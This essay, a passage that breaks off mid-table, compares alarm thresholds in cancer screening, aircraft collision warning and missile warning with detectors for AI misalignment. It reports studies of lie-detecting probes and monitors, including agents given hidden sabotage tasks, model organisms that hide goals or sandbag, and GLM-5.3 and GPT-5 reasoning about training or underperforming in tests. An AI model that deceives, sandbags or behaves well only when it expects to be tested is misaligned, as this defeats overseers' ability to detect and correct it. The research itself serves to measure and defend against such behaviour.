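# What cancer screening, aircraft collision warnings and nuclear early warning teach about alarms for AI misalignment

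## How alarm thresholds work in four fields

An alarm for AI misalignment is a procedure that turns uncertain evidence about an AI model into a decision to act. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend, for example by knowingly deceiving them. A misalignment detector is any test whose output people treat as evidence of misalignment. It may be a small classifier attached to the model's internals, a second model that reads transcripts, or a long investigation by a team of auditors. For every detector, someone must set a threshold, which is the amount of evidence needed to sound the alarm.

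Doctors who screen for cancer, engineers who build aircraft collision warnings and officers who watch for missile attack have set thresholds of this kind for decades. In all three fields, harmless and dangerous cases can produce the same evidence. A cyst can resemble a tumour on an X-ray. Two aircraft landing safely on parallel runways can fly close enough together to meet the criteria for a collision warning, and natural sources of heat can resemble a burning rocket motor. Because of this overlap, no threshold can eliminate both false alarms and missed dangers. A threshold low enough to catch nearly every dangerous case will also flag many harmless ones, and raising it reduces the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous cases.

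### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, the standard account of this trade-off, grew out of work in the 1950s on radar and other electronic receivers, whose operators had to tell a faint signal from noise. In *Signal Detection Theory*, the psychologist Landy dates the earliest papers to 1954 and says they came from the mathematics and engineering of noisy communication channels.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the theory with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease. High pressure inside the eye usually goes with glaucoma, and low pressure usually does not. In their illustrative figures, normal eyes have pressures between 0 and 40, and eyes with glaucoma between 10 and 50. A graph of how often each pressure occurs has two overlapping humps, one for each group, with the glaucoma hump further to the right. A reading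 between 10 and 40 can come from either kind of eye. A doctor who treats every reading of 30 or more as positive has set the threshold at 30.

Four outcomes are then possible:

| | Reading of 30 or more | Reading below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye with glaucoma | Hit (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| Normal eye | False alarm (false positive) | Correct rejection (true negative) |

Two rates describe the whole table. Sensitivity is the share of eyes with glaucoma that reach the threshold, which on the graph is the part of the glaucoma hump to the right of 30. The false-positive rate is the share of normal eyes that reach the threshold, or the part of the normal hump to the right of 30. The other two rates follow by subtraction. For example, a test with a sensitivity of 80% misses 20% of eyes with glaucoma. If the doctor lowers the threshold to 20, sensitivity and the false-positive rate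 both rise because more of each hump lies to the right of the threshold, and both fall if the doctor raises it to 35.

At a pressure of 30, the glaucoma hump is roughly twice as high as the normal one, so a diseased eye is about twice as likely as a normal eye to give exactly that reading. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. At a pressure of 20, it is about one half. Choosing a threshold means choosing the likelihood ratio at which to act. A formula gives the best choice, based on how common the condition is and how much harm each kind of error does.

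How far apart the humps lie is a separate matter from where the threshold sits, and the theory has a separate measure for it. In the standard version both humps are bell curves of the same width, and the measure, d-prime, is the distance between their centres in units of that width:

d′ = (average for dangerous cases − average for harmless cases) / standard deviation

A d-prime of zero means that the humps coincide and the evidence is worthless. Nobody needs to see the humps to calculate it, because the two error rates are enough:

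d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. Landy works through an experiment in which an observer says whether a faint signal is present. The observer says "yes" in 47 of 60 trials with a signal and in 21 of 60 trials without one. These rates, 0.783 and 0.35, have z values of 0.784 and −0.385, which give a d-prime of 1.169.

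If the same observer becomes more cautious and raises the threshold by one standard deviation, false alarms drop from 21 to about 5 in 60, but hits also drop, from 47 to about 25. D-prime stays the same because the observer distinguishes signal from noise exactly as well as before and is only more reluctant to say "yes".

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every possible trade-off between sensitivity, on the vertical axis, and the false-positive rate, on the horizontal axis, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The curve runs from the lower left corner, where the alarm never sounds, to the upper right, where it always does. If the evidence is worthless, the curve is a straight diagonal. Better evidence makes it bulge towards the upper left, where sensitivity is high and false alarms are few. The slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold,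 so the curve is steep where the threshold is strict and flattens as the threshold becomes more lenient.

Drawing the curve requires a graded answer rather than just "yes" or "no". If a radiologist rates each image on a five-point scale of confidence, the ratings from a single session provide four thresholds. An analyst counts only the top rating as positive, then the top two, and so on, and plots a point for each threshold.

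The curve matters because it is hard to tell from two pairs of error rates alone whether they reflect different skill or only different thresholds. Swets and colleagues imagine a radiologist who acts whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%, and who detects 80% of cancers with a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises these figures to 95% and 50%. The radiologist then detects cancer in 15 more of every 100 women who have it, and wrongly alarms 30 more of every 100 women who don't. Assuming equal bell curves, d-prime is 1.68 at the 5% threshold and 1.64 at the 2% threshold, so the two points lie on almost the same curve and nearly all of the difference comes from the threshold.

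A common summary of the curve is the area beneath it as a share of the whole graph, which runs from 0.5 for chance to 1.0 for perfect separation. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case shows stronger evidence than a randomly chosen harmless one. A radiologist with an area of 0.75 who compares a mammogram from a woman with cancer and one from a woman without will correctly pick the one with cancer 75% of the time. For bell curves of equal width, the area follows from d-prime. The difference between the two scores has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the area is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below d′/√2. That gives about 0.80 for Landy's observer and 0.88 for the imaginary radiologist. However, the area averages over all thresholds, while an alarm in use has only one, and two tests with the same area can perform quite differently at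 that threshold.

### Four alarm systems

In breast screening the evidence is a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, which a radiologist checks for signs such as a mass, sand-like grains of calcium or a change since the previous image. If something looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. These may include enlarged X-rays, ultrasound and finally a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for laboratory analysis. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports that 68,664 women in England were sent for further checks in 2023–24, of whom 16,677 had cancer. A year later the service screened 2.15 million women and found cancer in 9 of every 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). American clinics perform about 43 million mammography procedures a year, according to the FDA's *MQSA National Statistics*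 (2025). Nobody has to decide in a hurry, and the Northern Ireland Breast Screening Programme's *BSP Annual Report 2023-24* (2026) shows that 98.7% of the women who needed further tests were offered an appointment within three weeks of their mammogram. Doctors also usually learn whether the alarm was right, because tissue analysis settles most suspicious cases. For women with a clear result, they rely on years of follow-up without symptoms, as Swets and colleagues point out. Recall and biopsy are separate decisions with their own error rates, so the BCSC's *Performance Measures* (2026), from a US research consortium on breast screening, reports the share of true alarms separately for abnormal readings, biopsy recommendations and biopsies performed.

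Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, for occasions when air traffic control has failed to keep them apart. Kuchar and Drumm (2007) describe the system in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*. About once a second, it sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to track each aircraft, extends the aircraft's present course in a straight line and calculates the time until the closest approach. If a collision lies 20 to 48 seconds ahead, depending on altitude, a voice in the cockpit announces "traffic, traffic". This is a traffic advisory, and the pilots respond by looking for the other aircraft and preparing to act. If the situation worsens, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, with an instruction such as "climb, climb". The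 pilot should then disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand, unless doing so would itself be dangerous. Around Boston, Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory recorded 1,725 resolution advisories in roughly 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. Collisions are far rarer. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the present rate for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours, with more than 75 million hours flown each year. Many of the advisories are nuisance alerts, which meet the technical criteria when there is no danger, as when pilots on parallel approaches can see each other. Analysts can replay the radar tracks afterwards, but once a pilot has manoeuvred, they can only estimate what would have happened otherwise.

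*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), two senators' report on a series of false alerts, describes how the American system works. Satellites detect the infrared radiation of a burning rocket motor, and operators compare it with recordings of earlier Soviet launches. Within minutes, ground radars should pick up the missiles. If the data suggest a threat or are ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts hold a missile display conference. The second level, a threat assessment conference, brings in senior commanders, and the third, a missile attack conference, brings in the President. In 1979 the officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four events in 1979 and the first half of 1980 reached the second level, including a decaying rocket body, simulated data fed into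 the live computers by mistake, and a faulty chip. No event had ever reached the third, but the chip failure sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimates that the President would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide. The volume of data has grown since 1980. According to the U.S. Space Force (2025), its missile warning unit tracked thousands of launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. A false alarm becomes obvious when no missile lands, if not sooner. But no one has been able to measure the system's sensitivity to a real nuclear attack, because there has never been one to measure it on.

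Misalignment detectors are much newer, and they work in very different ways. To build a probe, researchers give a model examples of, for example, honest and knowingly false statements and record its internal activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing an answer. They then train a small classifier to separate the two sets. The probe gives each new text a score, which is equivalent to the pressure in the eye. A transcript monitor is usually another language model. It reads what the first model wrote and did, sometimes including its written reasoning, and rates how suspicious the transcript is. Developers can run probes and monitors on every exchange while a model is in use, and can have a high score block an action before it takes effect. In an audit, people spend days or weeks on a single model, often with the help of AI tools. They question it, stage situations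 in which it could misbehave and examine its internals. They then judge the model as a whole, which may delay its release or send it back for training. Researchers often cannot establish whether a detector was right, because there is no agreed counterpart to the biopsy. The main exception is the model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw so that they can test detectors on it.

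| Alarm | Time available to decide | Number of cases | Does the truth come out? | What the alarm sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Weeks | 2.15 million women a year in England | Usually, through biopsy or years of follow-up | Recall, more imaging, sometimes biopsy |
| TCAS | 15 to 35 seconds for a resolution advisory | Nearby aircraft with transponders, throughout each flight | Partly; the pilot's manoeuvre changes the outcome | A climb, a descent or levelling off |
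| Missile warning | About 30 minutes of flight, under 10 for the President | Thousands of launches in two years | Within minutes for false alarms; no real attack has tested the system | Conferences, crews readying bombers, at the extreme a decision to launch |
| Misalignment detectors | Moments for a probe or monitor that can block an action, weeks for an audit | Anything from one model to every exchange | Rarely, except with model organisms | A blocked action, human review, retraining or a delayed release |

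## Defining a true alarm and measuring the detector's errors

To measure an alarm's sensitivity and false-positive rate, someone must first sort the cases into dangerous and harmless ones. This requires a definition of a true case and a way to apply it that does not depend on the alarm. Breast screening comes closest to having both, because a laboratory can examine the tissue.

### What counts as a true case

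A biopsy shows whether a radiologist was right to suspect breast cancer, but not whether finding it helped the woman. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms in her lifetime. Doctors call the detection of such a cancer overdiagnosis. The alarm counts as true because the biopsy found cancer, but the woman may go through surgery and radiotherapy she didn't need.

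Doctors cannot tell which women they have overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly every woman they diagnose and never see what the cancer would have done untreated. Researchers can only estimate the number by comparing a screened group with an unscreened one. Screening brings diagnoses forward, so the screened group has more known cancers at first. If all of those cancers would eventually have been diagnosed without screening, the unscreened group catches up some years after screening ends, and any excess that never disappears is overdiagnosis.

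Suppose that after 20 years doctors have diagnosed 66 cancers per 1,000 women in the screened group and 60 in the other. Screening found 30 of the 66. The excess of 6 is 9% of all cancers in the screened group, or 20% of those that screening found. Estimates of overdiagnosis can differ this much because researchers divide by different totals. They also come out too high if the follow-up is short, because some of the excess is then cancer that would have been diagnosed later without screening.

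TCAS has a similar gap between a correct alarm and a useful one. Its criteria are purely geometric, so pilots can meet them while doing exactly what they and the controllers intended. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, break down the resolution advisories from more than four years of monitoring in the United States:

| Type of encounter | Share of resolution advisories |
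|---|---|
| Pilots keeping 500 feet apart vertically by sight | 51% |
| Traffic pattern around an airport | 15% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 12% |
| Controllers keeping aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically | 6% |
| Other | 16% |

In the largest group, two aircraft fly level in clear weather with 500 feet between them. In the 1,000-foot encounters, one aircraft is often climbing or descending towards its assigned altitude. TCAS projects that aircraft's path in a straight line, through the assigned altitude and into the path of the other aircraft, because it has no information that the pilot is about to level off. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80% of alerts came during normal procedures that posed no risk of collision.

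Whether such an advisory counts as an error depends on the definition of a true alarm. TCAS makes very few errors if every alarm that meets the geometric criteria counts as true, but most of its alarms are false if only those that prevent a collision count. Aviation analysts use both definitions by treating nuisance alerts as a separate category. Engineers can infer from a nuisance alert that the equipment works and that the criteria need attention.

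Misalignment is harder to define than either cancer or a collision course, because it concerns a model's goals, which no laboratory can examine. Researchers therefore test detectors on something narrower. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, chose the knowing falsehood, a statement that the model believes to be false. In their notation, a model M commits one if its final response asserts at least one statement s for which

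Bel_M(not-s | C)

Here C is everything that comes before the response, including the model's written reasoning, and Bel_M means that the model believes what follows in that context. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The context clearly supports it. For example, a search tool has just returned a fact, and the model then reports the opposite.
- The model gives one answer when nothing pushes it either way, and a different answer under some pressure or incentive. The unpressured answer counts as the belief.
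- The model did well on training data that it could have mastered only by absorbing the statement as true.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if anyone who reads the transcript can identify it, whichever model wrote it. They call the others introspective, because labeling them depends on facts about the model. For example, a denial of having a secret goal can be honest from one model and a lie from another.

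This definition misses some misalignment and includes some behavior that isn't misaligned. It leaves out a model that misleads a user by choosing which true facts to mention. If a user asks a model to bluff in a game, the bluff meets the definition, so an alarm would be correct but unnecessary, like a collision warning for aircraft on parallel approaches. The definition also covers a true statement that the model takes to be false.

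For models that act as agents, with access to tools such as a command line or a bank account, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a different definition. They gave an agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. Steps counted as true cases from the first action that served the side task onward. One of their two test environments, BashArena, uses system-administration tasks, with side tasks such as disabling a firewall. But 610 of its 628 tasks involve a database server that the agent can reach only by adding the server to the firewall's list of permitted addresses. Of about 627 honest runs per model, between 428 and 489 contained an action that read or edited that list, and some honest agents switched the firewall off while looking for a fault and restored it later. Only the text of the user's request shows whether such a step is sabotage. Almost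 all the steps in honest runs that the labelling model wrongly labelled as sabotage were these firewall steps, so the overlap affected the labels used to judge the detectors as well as the detectors themselves.

### Finding the cases that the alarm missed

False alarms are fairly easy to count because each one leads to an investigation, but misses are harder because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. Only women with a suspicious mammogram go on to a biopsy, so a researcher who counted cancers only among those women would find that the radiologist had missed none.

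Screening services get round this by waiting. If a woman is diagnosed with cancer within a set period after a clear mammogram, commonly a year, they count the cancer as missed. They can also use these cases to keep checking their radiologists' accuracy. The count may include a fast-growing tumour that did not exist on the day of the X-ray, and may leave out a slow one that the radiologist overlooked but that did not surface within the year. The method also depends on someone passing the results back, and Swets and colleagues note that radiologists do not always receive systematic reports of their own patients' laboratory results.

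A randomised trial can measure the combined effect of the alarm, the biopsy and the treatment. Researchers invite one group of women to screening, leave a similar group uninvited, and compare deaths from breast cancer over many years. True alarms that helped nobody therefore add nothing to the measured benefit. Such trials need very large groups, and by the time results are available, clinics may have replaced both the machines and the treatments.

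Aviation engineers start from recordings, because they cannot run a trial in which they withhold the alarm and count collisions. Each time TCAS issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts a message about the advisory and the other aircraft, as Katz and colleagues describe, and a monitoring programme stores these messages with radar tracks. These records gave Kochenderfer and colleagues more than 100,000 real encounters to replay with the logic of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, so that they could compare its alerts with those of TCAS.

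These recordings have the same defect as a count of biopsies, because they include only encounters in which TCAS sounded. They work well for measuring nuisance alerts but poorly for finding dangerous encounters that produced no alert. Real near collisions are also too rare to give a reliable rate, so engineers generate artificial encounters from an encounter model, which is a statistical description of how aircraft behave near one another.

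Katz and colleagues explain how engineers built the encounter models for ACAS X. The engineers searched nine months of radar tracks, covering much of the continental United States, for pairs of aircraft that came close together. From each pair they extracted variables such as altitude and speed, and they fitted a joint probability distribution that preserved the links between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. To simulate an encounter, a computer draws the starting position from one network of probabilities and uses a second to move both aircraft forward step by step. Where controllers are in contact with both aircraft, the model generates the two paths jointly, because an instruction to one pilot often depends on the position of the other aircraft.

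The computer can then fly the same encounters with and without the alarm. The outcome of interest is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. By one estimate, fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision. The main measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

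In earlier simulations, TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both carried it and both pilots followed their advisories. Flight records could not have supplied these figures, because no one knows which encounters would have ended in a collision without TCAS.

If the probability of a near collision is one in a billion, engineers need billions of simulated encounters to estimate it. They save time by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and giving each one less weight. If the simulator makes a certain encounter geometry 1,000 times too common, each near collision that results counts as one thousandth of an event. In stress tests, which do not estimate a rate, engineers vary speeds and miss distances to create the hardest cases they can think of. In a later technique, adaptive stress testing, a learning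 algorithm searches for the most likely ways the system could fail. Researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars and language models.

All these figures depend on how well the simulated pilots resemble real ones. TCAS assumes that a pilot responds after five seconds, but radar recordings show that pilots do not always behave as assumed. The developers of ACAS X therefore flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, partly to correct their simulator, and then tested the system on flights across the United States for nine months. Both exercises revealed problems that the developers had to fix.

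### One instrument, many error rates

In the 1970s, the US Air Force learned that a single error rate is a poor guide to how an instrument performs in daily use. Swets and colleagues describe how it sent 149 metal specimens around 17 bases to test how well its technicians could detect the kind of fatigue cracks that form in aircraft wings. 121 technicians inspected the specimens with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, a method that finds flaws by their effect on electric currents in the metal. Such studies are rare because the only reliable way to establish whether a specimen has a crack is to destroy it, and then it can't be used to test other technicians.

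Each technician's yes-or-no judgments of the specimens gave one point on the ROC graph. For both instruments, the points covered almost the whole usable area of the graph, with false-positive rates from zero to nearly 100%. The technicians therefore differed in skill as well as caution, because differences in caution alone would have placed the points along one curve. Technicians at the same base performed much alike, but the average area under the curve ranged from about 0.95 at the best base to 0.55 at the worst, which is barely better than guessing. A later study of technicians who inspected steam generators found that sensitivity to one typical fault varied by nearly 40 percentage points.

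An average over all 254 technicians would have misled the commander of almost any base. A published figure for a misalignment detector can mislead in the same way, because it describes one probe or monitor, at one threshold, on one model and one set of cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues applied ready-made thresholds to new models and found that the error rates varied widely. They set each threshold so that 5% of honest transcripts in their own data would trigger a false alarm, then tested the probes on answers that a model had changed because of a hint. On most of the larger models, their most complex probe caught 53 to 97% of the lies with false-positive rates of 0 to 7%, close to the target. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, the same design and another complex one raised false alarms on 20 to 97% of the honest answers.

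### Testing probes on known lies

To train their probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), a collection of 163,016 transcripts. Half contain a knowing falsehood and half are honest. About three quarters of the collection comes from existing datasets, to which they added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "yes" or "no". Since the original answer and the reply can each be honest or false, a probe cannot succeed just by detecting a false first answer. Another 18% comes from models that played deception games, lied under instructions or pressure, or continued a conversation in which the assistant had misbehaved. The rest covers special cases, such as assistants that misreport what a tool returned.

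All the falsehoods in FIBS are contextual or concern well-known facts, so the labels hold for any competent model. A check by another language model estimated that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. But the collection is largely artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning.

The simplest of the four probe designs takes the activations h at one layer of the model and at one point in the text, multiplies them by learned weights w and adds a constant b:

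score = w · h + b

In practice, the researchers averaged such scores over several layers. Their most complex design, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers at once, across every word fragment of the final exchange. In most tests, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in the answer "yes" and then "no", and took the difference between the two scores. Subtracting one score from the other corrects for a probe that scores a whole topic or setting too high.

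They first tested the probes on agents. In one scenario from SHADE-Arena, their other test environment, the user asks the agent to repay friends for a holiday, while a hidden instruction tells it to send at least $5,000 to someone else. Steps before the first wrongful action counted as harmless, so a probe that only detected the hidden instruction would have produced many false alarms. The best probe reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena. Among transcript monitors that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning, the best reached 0.977 and 0.976 but used much more computing power.

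Those areas are nearly the same, but the detectors differed more at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one probe on the model Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the wrongful steps than a monitor built on the large model Kimi K3. The researchers set the threshold using the same harmless steps on which they counted false alarms, so the rate is exactly 1% on those steps but would probably change in use.

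A harder test used lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. The researchers took eight model organisms trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each organism about its own goal, where a denial is a lie, and about goals it did not have, where a denial is honest. They removed the written reasoning before the axial probe read the activations.

| Model organism | What it does and denies | Area under the ROC curve | Lies caught at a false-positive rate of at most 2% |
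|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-labs | Steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company | 0.997 | 94% |
| Animal-welfare | Deflects requests that could increase animal suffering | 0.94 | 50% |
| Gender-female | Assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| Contextual-optimism | Gives uncritical praise to apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Hallucinated-citations | Invents references on AI safety | 0.91 | 37% |
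| Gender-male | Assumes that the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Self-promotion | Favours itself in comparisons of assistants | 0.90 | 17% |
| Math-sandbagger | Gives wrong answers to maths questions in English | 0.63 | 5% |

In the first row, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the lies of the bird-labs organism with the same denial from an organism for which it was true. The probe caught 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 3%, but they had trained this organism themselves, and it was by far the easiest of the eight. The median sensitivity was 40%, although the median area was 0.91. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.91 gives a sensitivity of only about 44% at a false-positive rate of 2%. The self-promotion organism has a larger area than the gender-female one, yet the probe caught barely a third as large a share of its lies.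 Each organism also has only 209 to 541 honest answers, so a limit of 2% allows between four and ten false alarms, and a few unusual answers can move the threshold.

A much simpler detector did about as well. The researchers asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This method had a median area of 0.91 and a median sensitivity of 39%. The probe's access to the model's internals therefore brought little advantage over a direct question on these organisms, although the probe did much better than the question on a few of them and much worse on others.

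The choice of test cases can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, because these models sometimes repeat false official positions. A language model rated how deceptive each answer was from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10. This removed 81 to 92% of each model's answers, including all the ambiguous ones. On the remaining answers, all four probes had areas under the curve of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. Difficult cases can lower the area. In a radiology study that Swets and colleagues describe, it was just 0.60 when six radiologists read the 56 hardest of 146 cases.

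### What model organisms leave unknown

Radiologists can learn from thousands of confirmed tumours, but AI researchers have no collection of highly capable models that became misaligned on their own and whose true goals are known. They use model organisms instead, because measuring a detector's sensitivity to a hidden goal usually requires planting the goal first. Any estimate of the detector's sensitivity to natural misalignment is therefore an extrapolation, and its accuracy depends on whether goals that arise by accident during training leave the same traces as planted ones.

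An organism may not even be lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned to say so by reflex, without any belief behind it. The study surveyed seven families of published organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A detector that raises no alarm on a model without such a hidden belief may therefore be correct.

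Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 organisms whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief while their answers denied it. They wrote instructions for the behaviour, collected a model's responses under those instructions, had a second model tidy the responses, and then trained the first model on them with the instructions removed. They also checked whether the belief affected tasks outside the training. One organism's hidden belief was that its user was a woman. When the user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, but when asked about the user's gender, it denied knowing it.

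The study used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of honest cases that a detector correctly passes, so guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers told ordinary models to lie about trivia, two probes and a classifier based on the models' answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the organisms, the same three detectors scored only 0.50 to 0.65. A language model given the organisms' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only organisms whose reasoning revealed their deception.

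This last problem is hard to avoid, because to prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a researcher has to detect the lie some other way. The test can then include only lies that at least one method can detect, just as a count of biopsies includes only women whose scans a radiologist found suspicious. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly kept only lies that a monitor had recognised from the organism's reasoning. Nobody has measured how probes perform on a model that hides its goal as effectively in its reasoning as in its answers, which is when a developer would most need them.

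Seven of the eight organisms in the FIBS study came from an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, so the two studies' results are partly comparable. On these seven, with honest answers to control questions as the comparison, the best probe from the earlier study had a median area under the ROC curve of 0.75, and the axial probe had 0.94. If the probe scores follow bell curves of equal width, these areas correspond to balanced accuracies of at most about 0.68 and 0.86. The earlier probe was trained on one model's true and false answers about which country a city is in, while the axial probe was trained on the whole of FIBS. The axial probe's more complex design accounts for between about half and all of the gap, depending on which layer the simpler probes read. The activations in this comparison came from text that contained the organisms' reasoning, which included the goal, so the axial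 probe had an easier task than in the test with the reasoning removed.

The newer study therefore overturns the conclusion that probes fail on trained liars, but not the wider conclusion that Cooney and colleagues drew. They distinguished between using a lie detector as one of several tools in an audit, where a moderate signal is enough, and using it to support a confident claim about what a model believes, such as being at least 95% sure that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. A probe that misses 60% of the lies from a typical organism may be useful in an audit, but its failure to flag a lie is only weak evidence for such a claim.

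The worst result in the table shows how hard it is to tell a faulty detector from a faulty label. The probe caught only 5% of the lies of the organism that gives wrong answers to maths questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that, in a conversation without maths, this model may not believe that it underperforms, which would make the label wrong. When they placed an example of its behaviour earlier in the conversation, the area under the curve rose from 0.63 to 0.93. A different detector that reads activations also had trouble with this organism. That supports their explanation, but it fits equally well with a lie that is hard for either detector to catch, and there is no equivalent of a biopsy to decide between the two.

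Even a correct reading may apply only to the situation in which the researcher took it. The bird-labs organism promotes its cloud company to business customers but behaves normally with users of the free version. When free users ask about this goal, it denies having one, and the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't have the goal while it is serving free users. If so, the probe was right not to flag most of the denials, but an auditor who tested only the free version would have passed a model that deceives business customers.

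Simple mistakes can distort the figures too. Cooney and colleagues repeated a test of a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025, where the reported sensitivity was at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the sensitivity was 73.2%.

### When the model may recognise the test

Error rates from a test can carry over to daily use as long as the cases and the people judging them are similar. A tumour looks the same on an X-ray in a research trial as in routine screening, and a crack in a metal specimen does not change from one air base to the next. A language model, however, processes the test itself as part of its input, and it may behave differently if it identifies the situation as a test.

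Models can reason about such things without prompting. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes an example found while reviewing routine evaluations of GLM-5.3 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In its written reasoning, the model occasionally considered that developers might use its outputs for training. It reasoned, for example, that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The test scenarios mentioned neither training nor future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke the behaviour.

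In these examples GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. A misaligned model could use the same reasoning to behave well while it expected its actions to affect its training, then pursue its own goals afterwards. A test during training would then find nothing wrong. Højmark and Newman think the habit of reasoning this way probably grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn rewards during training. They want researchers to look for it throughout training, since a test of the finished model may come too late.

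An older case comes from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, which reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed in tests to keep capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly influenced how deceptively it behaved.

Researchers cannot simply correct for this, because awareness of a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the testers reward obedience to every instruction, including dangerous ones, and so appear worse than it is. It is also hard to tell whether a model thinks it is in a test. After one period of training aimed at capabilities, OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell in some scenarios because the model's reasoning about its situation was so convoluted.

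If developers train a model against a detector, the error rates measured beforehand may no longer hold, because the training can change what the detector relies on as well as the behaviour it is meant to find. Developers can do this by accident, and Hollinsworth and colleagues point to several incidents in which they put training pressure on the written reasoning that monitors read. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors on organisms trained against them, and they regard such a test as an important next step.

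## Estimating how rare misalignment is and what one alarm means

A detector's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that come from dangerous cases. It depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all tested cases that are dangerous. A developer who knows the error rates exactly therefore still needs the base rate to work out how likely an alarm is to be true.

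### Calculating the share of true alarms

Suppose a detector with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f checks a large number of cases, and a fraction p of them are dangerous. Dangerous cases that set off the alarm then make up s × p of the total, and harmless cases that set it off make up f × (1 − p). Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives

positive predictive value = s p / (s p + f (1 − p))

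Of the women whom the English breast screening service sent for further checks in 2023–24, about 24% had cancer, so 24% of its alarms were true. A year later it found cancer in 9 of every 1,000 women screened. If 24% of alarms were true in that year as well, the service recalled about 37 women in every 1,000, of whom 28 had no cancer. Assume that mammograms catch 90% of cancers. Then 10 in every 1,000 women had the disease, the other 990 accounted for the 28 false alarms, and the false-positive rate was 2.8%. With these values the formula gives

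0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.028 × 0.99) = 0.245

The answer has to match the count of recalls, because the false-positive rate came from that count. But the calculation shows why three quarters of the alarms can be false even though radiologists wrongly recall fewer than 3% of healthy women, because they examine 99 women without cancer for every woman who has it.

The arithmetic is easier with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by its likelihood ratio, s/f. For the English figures this ratio is about 32, so odds of 1 to 99 become 32 to 99, or roughly 1 to 3.

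A test can therefore be nearly conclusive in one group and nearly worthless in another. Swets and colleagues give the error rates of a blood test for HIV from the 1980s, which had a sensitivity of 92% and a false-positive rate of 5%. They also list estimates of how common the infection was in four groups that took such tests. If the error rates were the same in every group, the formula gives these results:

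| Group tested | Infected per 100,000 | Share of positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk blood donors | 30 | 0.5% |
| High-risk blood donors | 95 | 1.7% |
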